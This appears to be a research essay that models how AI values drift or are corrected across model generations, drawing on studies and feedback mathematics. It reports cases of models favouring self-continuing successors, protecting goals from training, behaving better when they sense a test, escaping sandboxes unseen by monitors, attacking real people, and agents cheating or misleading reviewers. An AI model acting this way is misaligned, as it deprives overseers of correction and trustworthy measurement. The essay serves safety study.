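Surprisingly, these values passed to the students even though the training text had nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model that has a strong preference for one animal continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers, and a student model trains on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. A control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher does so much less often.

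van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and found that it varies enormously. In the most striking case, a Qwen student that had learned from a Trump-loving teacher's numbers named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. No teacher can name Trump more than 100% of the time, so the slope was at least 0.78. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals, which is a negative slope. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

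Inspecting the data would not have helped, because a statistical classifier did barely better than chance at telling a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Tang and Yen could locate part of the signal only because they had both teachers. They looked for the places, about 2% of the text, where the other teacher would have chosen a different next word or symbol. Leaving those places out of training cut the gap between the students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model paraphrase all the answers reduced the gap in some cases but never eliminated it.

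Whether a trait passes from teacher to student depends largely on whether they share a base model, the network from which both started. Cloud and colleagues proved that if they do, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that gave the teacher its trait. The proof requires a shared base model and, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), so does the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extended the shared-base result to seven new tasks.

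This probably doesn't hold for every kind of data, so it offers only limited reassurance to a company that builds each new flagship from scratch. Tang and Yen's Granite students came from a different developer's base model than their Qwen teachers and still inherited most of the difference. One proposed explanation is that two unrelated models represent ordinary language in similar ways but represent arbitrary number sequences differently.

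A more basic objection is that the effect may depend on the training method. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences passed through numbers best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained the whole model. The effect also varied with the test prompt. At rank 32, students of a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves 50% of the time if the test used the same standing instruction as training, but only 13% of the time if it had none, compared with 9% for the original model.

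The dispute over rank is not settled. According to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cited in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data. König and colleagues and Tang and Yen also trained add-ons, so their slopes may not apply when developers train whole models.

### Stories about AI in the training data

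A new base model also learns from text about AI, and older models increasingly write such text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of this text by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For two of the four, about 1% of the training text came from millions of articles, stories and lecture transcripts, written by existing language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave all four models questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model must say whether it would design its successor to follow its developers' goals or its own.

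| Training text | Share of misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% |

The good stories also helped on questions drawn from a textbook, for which Tice and colleagues had produced no matching stories. The rate on those questions fell from 40% to 6%.

Later training weakened the effect without removing it. After all four models went through the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the second test also instructed the models to behave well. The model trained on bad stories ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest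 that a model trained on plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, a worse starting point can lead to a better successor, which no straight-line rule with a positive slope allows.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results with the same stories. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on them after basic training and before reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, good stories still led to better answers than bad ones, but by a smaller margin. In realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, the difference mostly vanished, and in several tests the model trained on bad stories behaved better. OpenAI concluded that the method had not meaningfully improved alignment for this model,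 though other versions of it might. An estimate from multiple-choice questions alone could therefore greatly overstate how much of an early influence remains in a model's behavior.

### When the model has a say in its successor

In all these experiments the teacher passes on its values without trying to. A model that helps to design its successor could also do so on purpose, as Hao and Ho found when they gave their five models hypothetical control over a successor. They trained a separate version of each model for each of five self-conceptions, in which "I" means the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version stated only what the model is and when it would cease to exist, with no wishes, plans or value judgements.

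In the first scenario, models chose whether their successor should continue the current model, obey it or follow the human operator. The original models chose the operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator in only 43%, 46% and 41% of answers, respectively, and in most other cases made the successor a continuation of themselves. Versions that identified with their weights or running process, which a successor cannot share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

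In the second scenario, the successor's training data gave equal shares to six self-conceptions, and a model could leave the shares alone or raise one of them to half. The trained versions raised the share for their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of answers. The original models had no installed self-conception to favour, but they still raised one of the shares in 67% of answers.

In a third scenario, the successor could have either the current model's preferences or different ones. Even the original models chose to pass on their own preferences in 98% of answers. It seems that the models already had this tendency before Hao and Ho trained them, and that the training extended it to other things a model might regard as itself.

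Hao and Ho conclude that once a model has a self-conception its successor could share, nobody can assume it will build that successor as required. Their evidence is narrower, because the models picked from fixed options in imaginary situations, no successor existed, and each version came from a single training run with one random seed. Agreement across five models makes a fluke less likely, but the answers might not predict what a model would do with real training data. To estimate a slope from such choices, someone would have to train the successor on the mix the model chose and test what it had inherited.

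A model may also try to influence what training does to it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Nothing in the test situations mentioned training, and nobody had tried to provoke this reasoning.

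In these cases GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model can behave well during training so that training doesn't change its goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, and they urge developers who find it to say so publicly. A model that succeeded in protecting its goals would push the slope towards 1, whatever its values were. That would help if those values were already very close to the intended ones, but otherwise it would weaken the correction people were relying on.

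### What happens to a deviation after the handover

Developers keep changing a student model after it learns from its teacher, so the slope that matters includes any later correction. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a misaligned model recovers by itself within a single conversation, so it did not measure a restoring force across generations. Master's students tried to talk the Italian model Minerva-7B into unsafe answers, and succeeded at least once in 202 of 597 conversations, according to an automatic safety classifier. In 87 of those, the model later gave a safe answer, often only for a few turns.

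The model's parameters never changed, so the next generation would have had no deviation to inherit. Some apparent recoveries may also have come from a milder user question or a classifier error, since the classifier agreed with human judgements about 77% of the time. A larger classifier found recoveries in only 66 of 193 unsafe conversations.

Tang and Yen offer a better test because they trained their students further after the handover. They compared students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the unmodified one. The first kind of further training used general safety examples and rewarded preferred answers over rejected ones. It made all the students more willing to avoid harm, but left 88% of the difference between the two Qwen students and 42% of the difference between the two Granite students. Relative to the teachers' gap of 25.7 points, the slope of the whole process was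 about 0.50 for Qwen and 0.27 for Granite.

The second kind, plain imitation of safety examples, nearly erased the difference between the Qwen students, which ended less than half a point apart. Judged by contraction alone, it was the most successful treatment. But it also made both students much less safe than before. They avoided harm only about 3% of the time, down from 46% and 31%, and complied with 60% of harmful requests in another test, up from about 21%.

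### From one handover to ten

If the slope stayed constant, one measurement would be enough to predict a whole line of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with an implanted preference for owls in Qwen2.5-7B. They followed three lines of models for ten handovers, each time training a fresh copy of the base model only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. After one handover the rate was 55.6%, so a constant slope would have left 0.3% after ten. The measured rate after ten was 21.1%. The original base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

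The share of owl mentions that survived each handover rose from 56% at the first to an average of 86% over the next four and 93% over the last five. The first handover lost more partly because it was the only one that switched from text about owls to numbers. But a measure of the trait based on the network's internal activity showed the same slowing. It fell to 57.5% of the first model's level by the tenth generation, and its decline fitted a curve on which each doubling of the number of handovers reduces it by only about 7%. On that curve, 45% would remain after a hundred handovers. If each further handover instead multiplied the measure by 0.985, the recent average, only 15% would remain. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at a lasting level.

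When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instruction that every generation had seen in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the internal measure stayed positive on every prompt. A developer who looked only at the answers given without the instruction would have estimated the slope as zero.

These lines may decay faster or slower than typical ones, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first models for their large output of usable numbers. Every generation also restarted from the same base model, which had no preference for owls and so acted as an anchor. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, show how much such a restart can matter. They implanted seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, and repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. When each cycle included a restart and the models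 were trained by plain imitation, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials on synthetic documents, they grew in only 12.

The traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. With a restart, the growth mostly vanished. This growth does not necessarily mean the slope is above 1, since a steady push in one direction with a slope of exactly 1 would look much the same until the trait reached its maximum.

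Slopes over several handovers have been measured only for traits that researchers implanted in fairly small open models. Nobody has published one for values that arose in ordinary training, in a line where each generation is a new and more capable model. Comparing a company's past releases would not supply it, because the methods changed along with the values. A proper measurement would require making two versions of one generation, taking both through the same series of handovers, and recording the gap between them after each. Changes of method would then affect both versions alike, but every training run would have to be done twice.

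## How strongly, how soon and how visibly errors are corrected

AI developers test each new model for unintended behaviour and train some of it away. Each measurement therefore affects the next model, which makes a line of models a feedback system. The correction matters as much as the inherited slope in determining whether the line settles near the intended values.

### Gain and steady-state error

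Suppose that without correction a deviation follows

x(n+1) = a·x(n) + d

Here a is the inherited slope, previously written s, and d is a constant push, a handover error that points the same way every time. Users' taste for flattery could produce such a push. The correction gain g is the fraction of a measured deviation that developers remove at each handover. Subtracting g·x(n) gives

x(n+1) = (a − g)·x(n) + d

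The line settles only if a − g lies between −1 and 1, so g must be greater than a − 1 and less than a + 1. Setting x(n+1) equal to x(n) gives the steady-state error, the deviation that remains after correction has settled:

x* = d/(1 − a + g)

If a = 1.05 and d = 1, a gain of 0.05 cancels the growth but lets the push accumulate forever. A gain of 0.25 leaves an error of 5, and a gain of 0.55 leaves 2. At a gain of 1.05, developers remove all the deviation the model inherited, leaving an error of 1 from the push at the latest handover. Stronger correction overshoots, so successive models land on alternate sides of the fixed point, and beyond 2.05 the swings grow. Even at that limit, the formula gives an error of about 0.5. Proportional correction can never bring the error to zero, because a model with no deviation would receive no correction, and the push would move its successors away again.

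Giving an outside reference weight w in the training signal has the same effect as a gain of w·a, except that it also introduces the reference's own errors.

### Correction from old measurements

Some faults come to light only after a model has been in use for a while, when its successors already exist. If developers respond to the deviation of L generations ago, the rule becomes

x(n+1) = a·x(n) − g·x(n−L) + d

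The steady-state error is the same as before, but a gain that was safe can now make the line unstable. The limit is easiest to find for a = 1. The push only shifts the fixed point, so set d = 0 and try a solution of the form x(n) = zⁿ, where z is a complex number. This gives

z^L·(z − 1) = −g

At the edge of stability the deviation swings in a regular wave that neither grows nor fades, which means that z has length 1 and turns through some angle θ per generation. The length of z − 1 is then 2 sin(θ/2), so g = 2 sin(θ/2). The directions of the two sides first agree at θ = π/(2L + 1). The line is therefore stable for positive gains below

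2 cos(Lπ/(2L + 1))

which is 2, 1 and 0.62 for L = 0, 1 and 2. Since the steady-state error is d/g when a = 1, a lower limit on the gain also means a larger error. With d = 1 it must exceed 0.5, 1 and 1.6 respectively.

The table follows a deviation of 1 that first appears in generation 0, with a = 1 and no further push.

| Generation | g = 0.8, L = 0 | g = 0.8, L = 2 | g = 0.3, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
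| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −1.40 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −1.56 | −0.11 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −1.08 | −0.23 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 1.29 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.15 | −0.16 |

In the middle column, the first correction reaches generation 3 and removes most of the problem. Generations 4 and 5 then receive corrections for faults that generations 1 and 2 had, which push the line far past zero. Generation 8 looks almost perfect, but the deviation at generation 10 is twice as large as at the start. The weaker correction in the last column overshoots a little and then settles.

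A company that releases two generations a year is acting on year-old information when L = 2. Growth makes the delay more dangerous because the gain must also exceed a − 1. With L = 2, no value of the gain works once a reaches 1.5.

Developers can do better if they account for the corrections they have already made. When a = 1, they can take the old measurement, subtract the corrections made since, and respond to the result. Gains up to 2 are then safe again, and the steady-state error is d/g + L·d, since the estimate still misses the L most recent pushes. With g = 0.5, d = 1 and L = 2, the error is 4. But this method requires knowing how much each correction achieved, which is hard to predict for a new model.

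### Correction that accumulates

If the same fault returns in every generation, developers can strengthen the remedy each time instead of repeating it. Engineers call this integral correction, because it responds to the sum of past errors. In the earlier example with a = 1.05, d = 1 and g = 0.55, the deviation settles at 2. If, once it has, developers also subtract 0.1 times the sum of all earlier deviations, the deviation falls to 1.17 after four handovers and 0.19 after eight, dips slightly below zero and then settles at zero, where the accumulated correction exactly cancels the push. It can't settle anywhere else, because any lasting deviation would keep adding to the sum.

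This correction is only as accurate as the measurement. If a test always reads 2 points too low, the sum of its readings stops changing when the test reads zero. The true deviation then stays at 2, and more persistent correction would hold it there more firmly.

### What the tests fail to show

Observability is the degree to which a deviation shows up in what overseers can measure. If a test shows only a fraction p of the deviation, developers who think they are applying a gain of g apply only p·g. For the same example with g = 0.55 and no integral correction:

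| Visible fraction p | True steady-state error | Error that the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 9% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When the visible fraction falls from 100% to 20%, the true error grows more than eightfold, but the measured error rises only from 2.0 to 3.3, so developers watching the test would see a modest setback. Raising g would compensate if they knew p, but they would overcorrect if they overestimated the hidden part.

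A biased test adds a constant b to the true deviation. With a = 1 and no push, correction moves the line to x = −b, where the test reads zero, and a higher gain only gets it there faster. In the running example, a test that reads 2 points too low leaves a true error of 4.2 but shows 2.2. An unbiased test that registers half of the deviation would also show 2.2, so developers cannot tell from the reading alone which problem they have.

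Tests may miss some deviations entirely, such as how a model would act in a situation unlike any test. These deviations get no correction, whatever the value of g, so they follow a·x + d. If there is any push, they stay bounded only if a is below 1. Most of the slopes that experimenters have measured for single handovers are below 1, which is somewhat encouraging, but the bound may be far from the intended values.

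### Whether undetected misalignment accumulates

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal considered a population of AI agents whose values shift as they work, for example because they have long-term memory. Developers use lie detectors and other tests to find misaligned agents and retrain them to be aligned. The corrected agents eventually drift again, while agents whose misalignment no test detects stay as they are, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common. The general claim, which Clymer and colleagues call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, is that an aligned AI will usually become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good results on fixed and unreliable tests. The same reasoning would apply to a company that chooses between candidate successors by their test results.

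A small population model shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose that 10% of aligned agents become misaligned in each round, 95% of them visibly and 5% in a way that no test detects. Developers immediately restore all the visible ones. A hidden one returns to alignment with probability r per round, because a new test exposes it or because its values shift again. The hidden share H then follows

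H(n+1) = H(n) + 0.005·(1 − H(n)) − r·H(n)

and settles at 0.005/(0.005 + r).

| r | Hidden share after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 37.7% | 83% |
| 0.005 | 9.1% | 31.7% | 50% |
| 0.095 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5% |

With r = 0, the argument holds completely, no matter how rare the hidden kind is at first. The test results would also be falsely reassuring, because developers catch 9.5% of the population in the first round but only 5.8% after 100 rounds. The rate falls because fewer aligned agents remain to go visibly wrong.

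The last row corresponds to an objection that Clymer and colleagues raise to their own argument. They had compared alignment to the heat in a warm pot, a special arrangement that random change tends to destroy. But misalignment that no test detects is also a special arrangement, so random change tends to destroy it too. If hidden agents change as readily as aligned ones, and 95% of those changes are visible, then r is 0.095 and the hidden share never exceeds 5%. For drift to prevail, hidden misalignment must last longer than alignment or arise more easily.

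Clymer and colleagues suggest one reason it might: far more goals may be compatible with covert misalignment than with alignment, so random change would more often lead to covert misalignment. They know of no test of this claim. A more worrying possible reason, also from their scenario, is that an agent may try to protect its new values from retraining, which would bring r close to zero.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how fast they drifted and how easily tests could detect them. Correction removed the fast drifters first, so drift slowed and alignment declined only logarithmically with the number of rounds. When few agents drifted slowly at the start, much more misalignment built up before the slowdown. The speed of drift therefore depends on how easily developers can find stable agents to begin with.

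Their second simulation used gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, on a toy model with four parameters, one of which was the detector's bias. Whenever the detector reported misalignment, training made the model more aligned but also made the detector slightly less likely to report misalignment. Eventually the model could be half misaligned while the detector reported perfect alignment. In feedback terms, each correction reduced the visible fraction p. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. Such a penalty might exist in reality if a network could fool the detector only by distorting representations it needs for other tasks.

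The evidence from real models is thin. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-70B and saw little drift, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell, which their hypothesis does not predict. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning appears mostly benign although its developers did not train it to be honest or harmless. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents but might describe more powerful ones better.

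A commenter on Clymer and colleagues' post argued that damage to a model's fine-tuning should move it back towards its base model's behaviour, which might be incoherent and sometimes bad but would not amount to misaligned goals. If a model instead became coherently bad because developers rewarded it only for completing tasks, the commenter would not call this drift, because the training had aimed at the wrong goal. The commenter also doubted that today's alignment is a finished state that developers need only preserve, and expected better methods to account for the weaknesses of fine-tuning.

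The first point is a good reply to the comparison with heat, because it implies that random damage would lead to a fairly harmless result. It is a weaker reply to the population model, where the source of the hidden misalignment makes no difference. Rewarding the wrong goal would be a constant push d, and whatever part of its effect the tests miss would still accumulate.

### Models that recognise a test

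A test is biased if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that let AISI's monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of AISI's figures. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. In another, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, so the monitor caught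 at most 55% of Mythos 5.2's attempts. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and they come from a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

A model can consider that a situation may be a test without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) draws this distinction and criticizes Anthropic for reporting neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behavior. Anthropic did find signs in Mythos 5.2's internals that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

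A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the effect can be. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If the visible fraction p were each model's cheating rate with the line divided by its rate without it, p would be 0.93 for the older model and 0.21 for the newer one. In the running example, the steady-state error would rise from 2.2 to about 16. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions but was much harder to measure. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

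The bias can also run the other way. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the situation is simulated. Developers who know only that a model suspects it is being tested therefore don't know whether to adjust its score up or down.

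### Reading the model's internal state

Monitors that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, could reveal reasoning that the model does not write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

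Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors for its working systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the tools are becoming more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can raise p without bringing it to 1. Clymer and colleagues' second simulation also suggests that training a model against the monitors' readings could teach it to keep the same thoughts in a form the monitors miss.

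### Automated correction where failures have a score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, measured something close to a correction gain. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, testing them on three to five benchmarks and sharing the results. The score was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed. Treating that fraction as g, with a = 1.05 and d = 1 as before, gives:

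| Failure | Share of the gap closed | Steady-state error at that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a reward | 96% | 1.1 |
| Deception | 82% | 1.3 |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.6 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 2.8 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4.8 |

These gains are somewhat overstated, because each is the best of many noisy results, usually more than 150. The improvements still carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten failures, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, evidently because several different tests are harder to satisfy by accident than one.

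The corrections had side effects that the checks missed. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If developers compared each generation only with its predecessor, a loss of this size could go undetected every time. Comparing every generation with the same fixed model would reveal the accumulated loss.

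Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. An older model can therefore correct a stronger successor to a useful degree, at least when an audit can score the failures.

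The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving the model. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier result, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

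New or very rare failures have no benchmark for an automated researcher to improve against. Other failures may appear only during days of independent work, so each measurement takes a long run and developers can try far fewer remedies. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. In the feedback model, a successor would arrive before the developers had finished measuring its predecessor, and L would grow.

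## The lasting spread that random variation leaves

Training a model twice with the same recipe gives two somewhat different models, so part of every handover error is random. A contracting line still settles, but into a range of values around the fixed point rather than on the point itself.

### The size of the spread

Let x be the distance from the fixed point. Suppose each handover multiplies it by k and adds an independent random error e(n) with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

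x(n+1) = k·x(n) + e(n)

Because the new error is independent of the inherited deviation, their variances add. The variance V of the deviation therefore follows

V(n+1) = k²·V(n) + σ²

This is the one-line map again, with k² as its contraction factor. Its fixed point is σ²/(1 − k²), and the square root of that is the stationary spread:

s = σ/√(1 − k²)

The spread settles at 1.15σ for k = 0.5, 2.3σ for k = 0.9 and 7.1σ for k = 0.99. At k = 1 it keeps growing as σ√n. Bertrand and colleagues proved a similar result, that generative models retrained on finite samples stay near the fixed point with high probability.

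Random errors cause much smaller deviations than a constant push of the same size because they partly cancel. At k = 0.99, a push of σ at every handover would leave a deviation of 100σ. But random errors cancel slowly. Deviations j generations apart have a correlation of kʲ, which at k = 0.99 takes 69 handovers to fall to a half. A developer who watched ten generations of such a line would probably see all of them on the same side of the fixed point, and could easily mistake random variation for a constant push.

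### Small spreads in many dimensions

If values take many numbers to describe, the settled spread is a table, Σ, which satisfies

Σ = JΣJᵀ + Q

J is the Jacobian, and Jᵀ is the same table of slopes with rows and columns swapped. Q describes the random errors of a single handover. Its diagonal holds the variance in each direction, and its other entries show whether errors in two directions tend to occur together. Σ holds the same information about the settled deviations. The equation means that a handover changes the old spread to JΣJᵀ and adds Q, which brings the spread back to Σ. Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, uses this equation for errors of equal size in every direction. A solution exists if applying J repeatedly shrinks every deviation to zero.

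In the simplest case, all d directions have the same k and σ and don't affect one another. The squared deviations add up, so the total distance from the fixed point is typically s√d. For a description of values with 500 numbers, like the one Mazeika and colleagues used, with k = 0.9 and σ = 0.01, the spread in each dimension is only 0.023, but the typical total distance is 0.51. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.016, so almost every generation is about that far from the fixed point. Whether this matters depends on the shape of the basin. A typical generation is well inside if the line is safe whenever each value separately stays within 0.5 of its target, but it is outside if the total distance has to stay below 0.5.

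### When the damping varies too

Oversight, data and methods differ between handovers, so the contraction factor has an element of luck as well. Let A(n) be a random factor, drawn independently each time:

x(n+1) = A(n)·x(n) + e(n)

Even if some of the factors exceed 1, the line can still settle into a single distribution, whatever its starting point. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1999 that it does so if the average logarithm of the factor is negative and very large factors and errors are rare enough. The condition uses logarithms because successive factors multiply, so their logarithms add. *A survey of average contractive iterated function systems* (Stenflo, 2012) compares this condition with stricter ones.

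Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Its average logarithm is −0.14, so over a long run an old deviation shrinks by about 13% per handover, and the distribution settles. But the squared factor averages (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, so the variance grows by a quarter at every handover before the new error is added, and the settled distribution has infinite variance.

Harry Kesten's theorem describes the tail of such a distribution. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (Kevei, 2015) gives a version in which the tail depends on κ, the positive number for which the average of A^κ equals 1, where A is the random factor. Under mild further conditions, the chance of a deviation larger than t falls in proportion to t^−κ, even if the errors themselves are never large. For factors of 0.5 and 1.5, κ is 1 because the factors average exactly 1.

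| Equally likely factors | Average logarithm | Settled spread | κ | Doubling a high threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.1 | −0.30 | 1.9σ | 7.2 | 150 |
| 0.5 and 1.3 | −0.22 | 5.8σ | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | −0.14 | infinite | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 2.1 | +0.02 | never settles | – | – |

With constant damping and bell-curve errors, going from 3 spreads to 6 would divide the chance by more than a million.

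A line like the one in the third row is usually safe. Half of its handovers halve the deviation, and it can look well controlled for a long time. But five bad handovers in a row, which have a 1 in 32 chance, multiply the deviation by 7.6, so a good record is poor evidence about the worst case. In a record ten times as long, the largest deviation would be roughly ten times as large, compared with only about a quarter larger under constant damping.

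Stenflo remarks that changing the metric is usually appropriate when the logarithmic condition holds but the factors do not contract on average. Here, the square root of the ordinary distance works because it shrinks by an average factor of 0.97. This formally restores the contraction, but only by giving large deviations less weight.

Kesten's theorem assumes that the rule is linear for deviations of any size and that the factors are independent. People would presumably step in after an enormous deviation if they could see it, which would cut off the tail. But weak oversight is likely to last for several handovers, and bad factors that come in runs produce larger deviations than independent ones. Factors above 1 are plausible, since one pair of teachers in Tang and Yen's experiments gave a slope of 2.3, though from a small and noisy difference.

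### How long a line stays in its basin

As with a constant handover error, a line stays in a basin of half-width R if no error exceeds (1 − k)R. Bell-curve errors have no maximum size, so wherever the line is in the basin, there is some chance that the next error carries it out. Over enough handovers the line is certain to leave, and the important question is how long that takes.

Jung proved that, for small errors, the expected time grows like

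exp(½·(R/s)²)

The ratio of basin width to spread enters as a square inside an exponential, so modest changes in it have very large effects. The table gives estimates for R = 1 and σ = 0.1, assuming a linear rule inside the basin, independent bell-curve errors of constant size and a start at the fixed point. A line counts as lost once it crosses the basin's edge. The calculation treats the line's movement as continuous, then corrects for its moving only once per generation.

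| k | Spread s | Half-width of the basin in spreads | Expected handovers before escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 6.0 | about 500 million |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 4.4 | about 110,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.1 | about 2,000 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 | about 280 |

For k = 0.9, Jung's expression alone gives about 13,000 handovers, because it describes how the expected time grows but leaves out slower-changing factors. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.15 at the same k, the expected time falls from 110,000 handovers to about 600.

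No company will make 2,000 handovers soon. Over 20 handovers, the probability of escape at k = 0.95 is at most about 1%. Random escape is therefore a minor concern compared with a steady push, provided the line has constant damping and a basin several spreads wide. Two things could change this conclusion.

The shape of the rule affects how long it takes to leave a basin. Högnäs and Jung (2019), in *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*, studied curved rules, such as one for a population that stays near its usual level for a long time before it dies out. The pull towards the fixed point often weakens near the edge of a basin, so the last part of the way out is easier. For the rule x/2 + x³/2 with σ = 0.2, the exponential factor in the exit time is below 1,000, compared with about 12,000 for a straight line with the same slope at zero.

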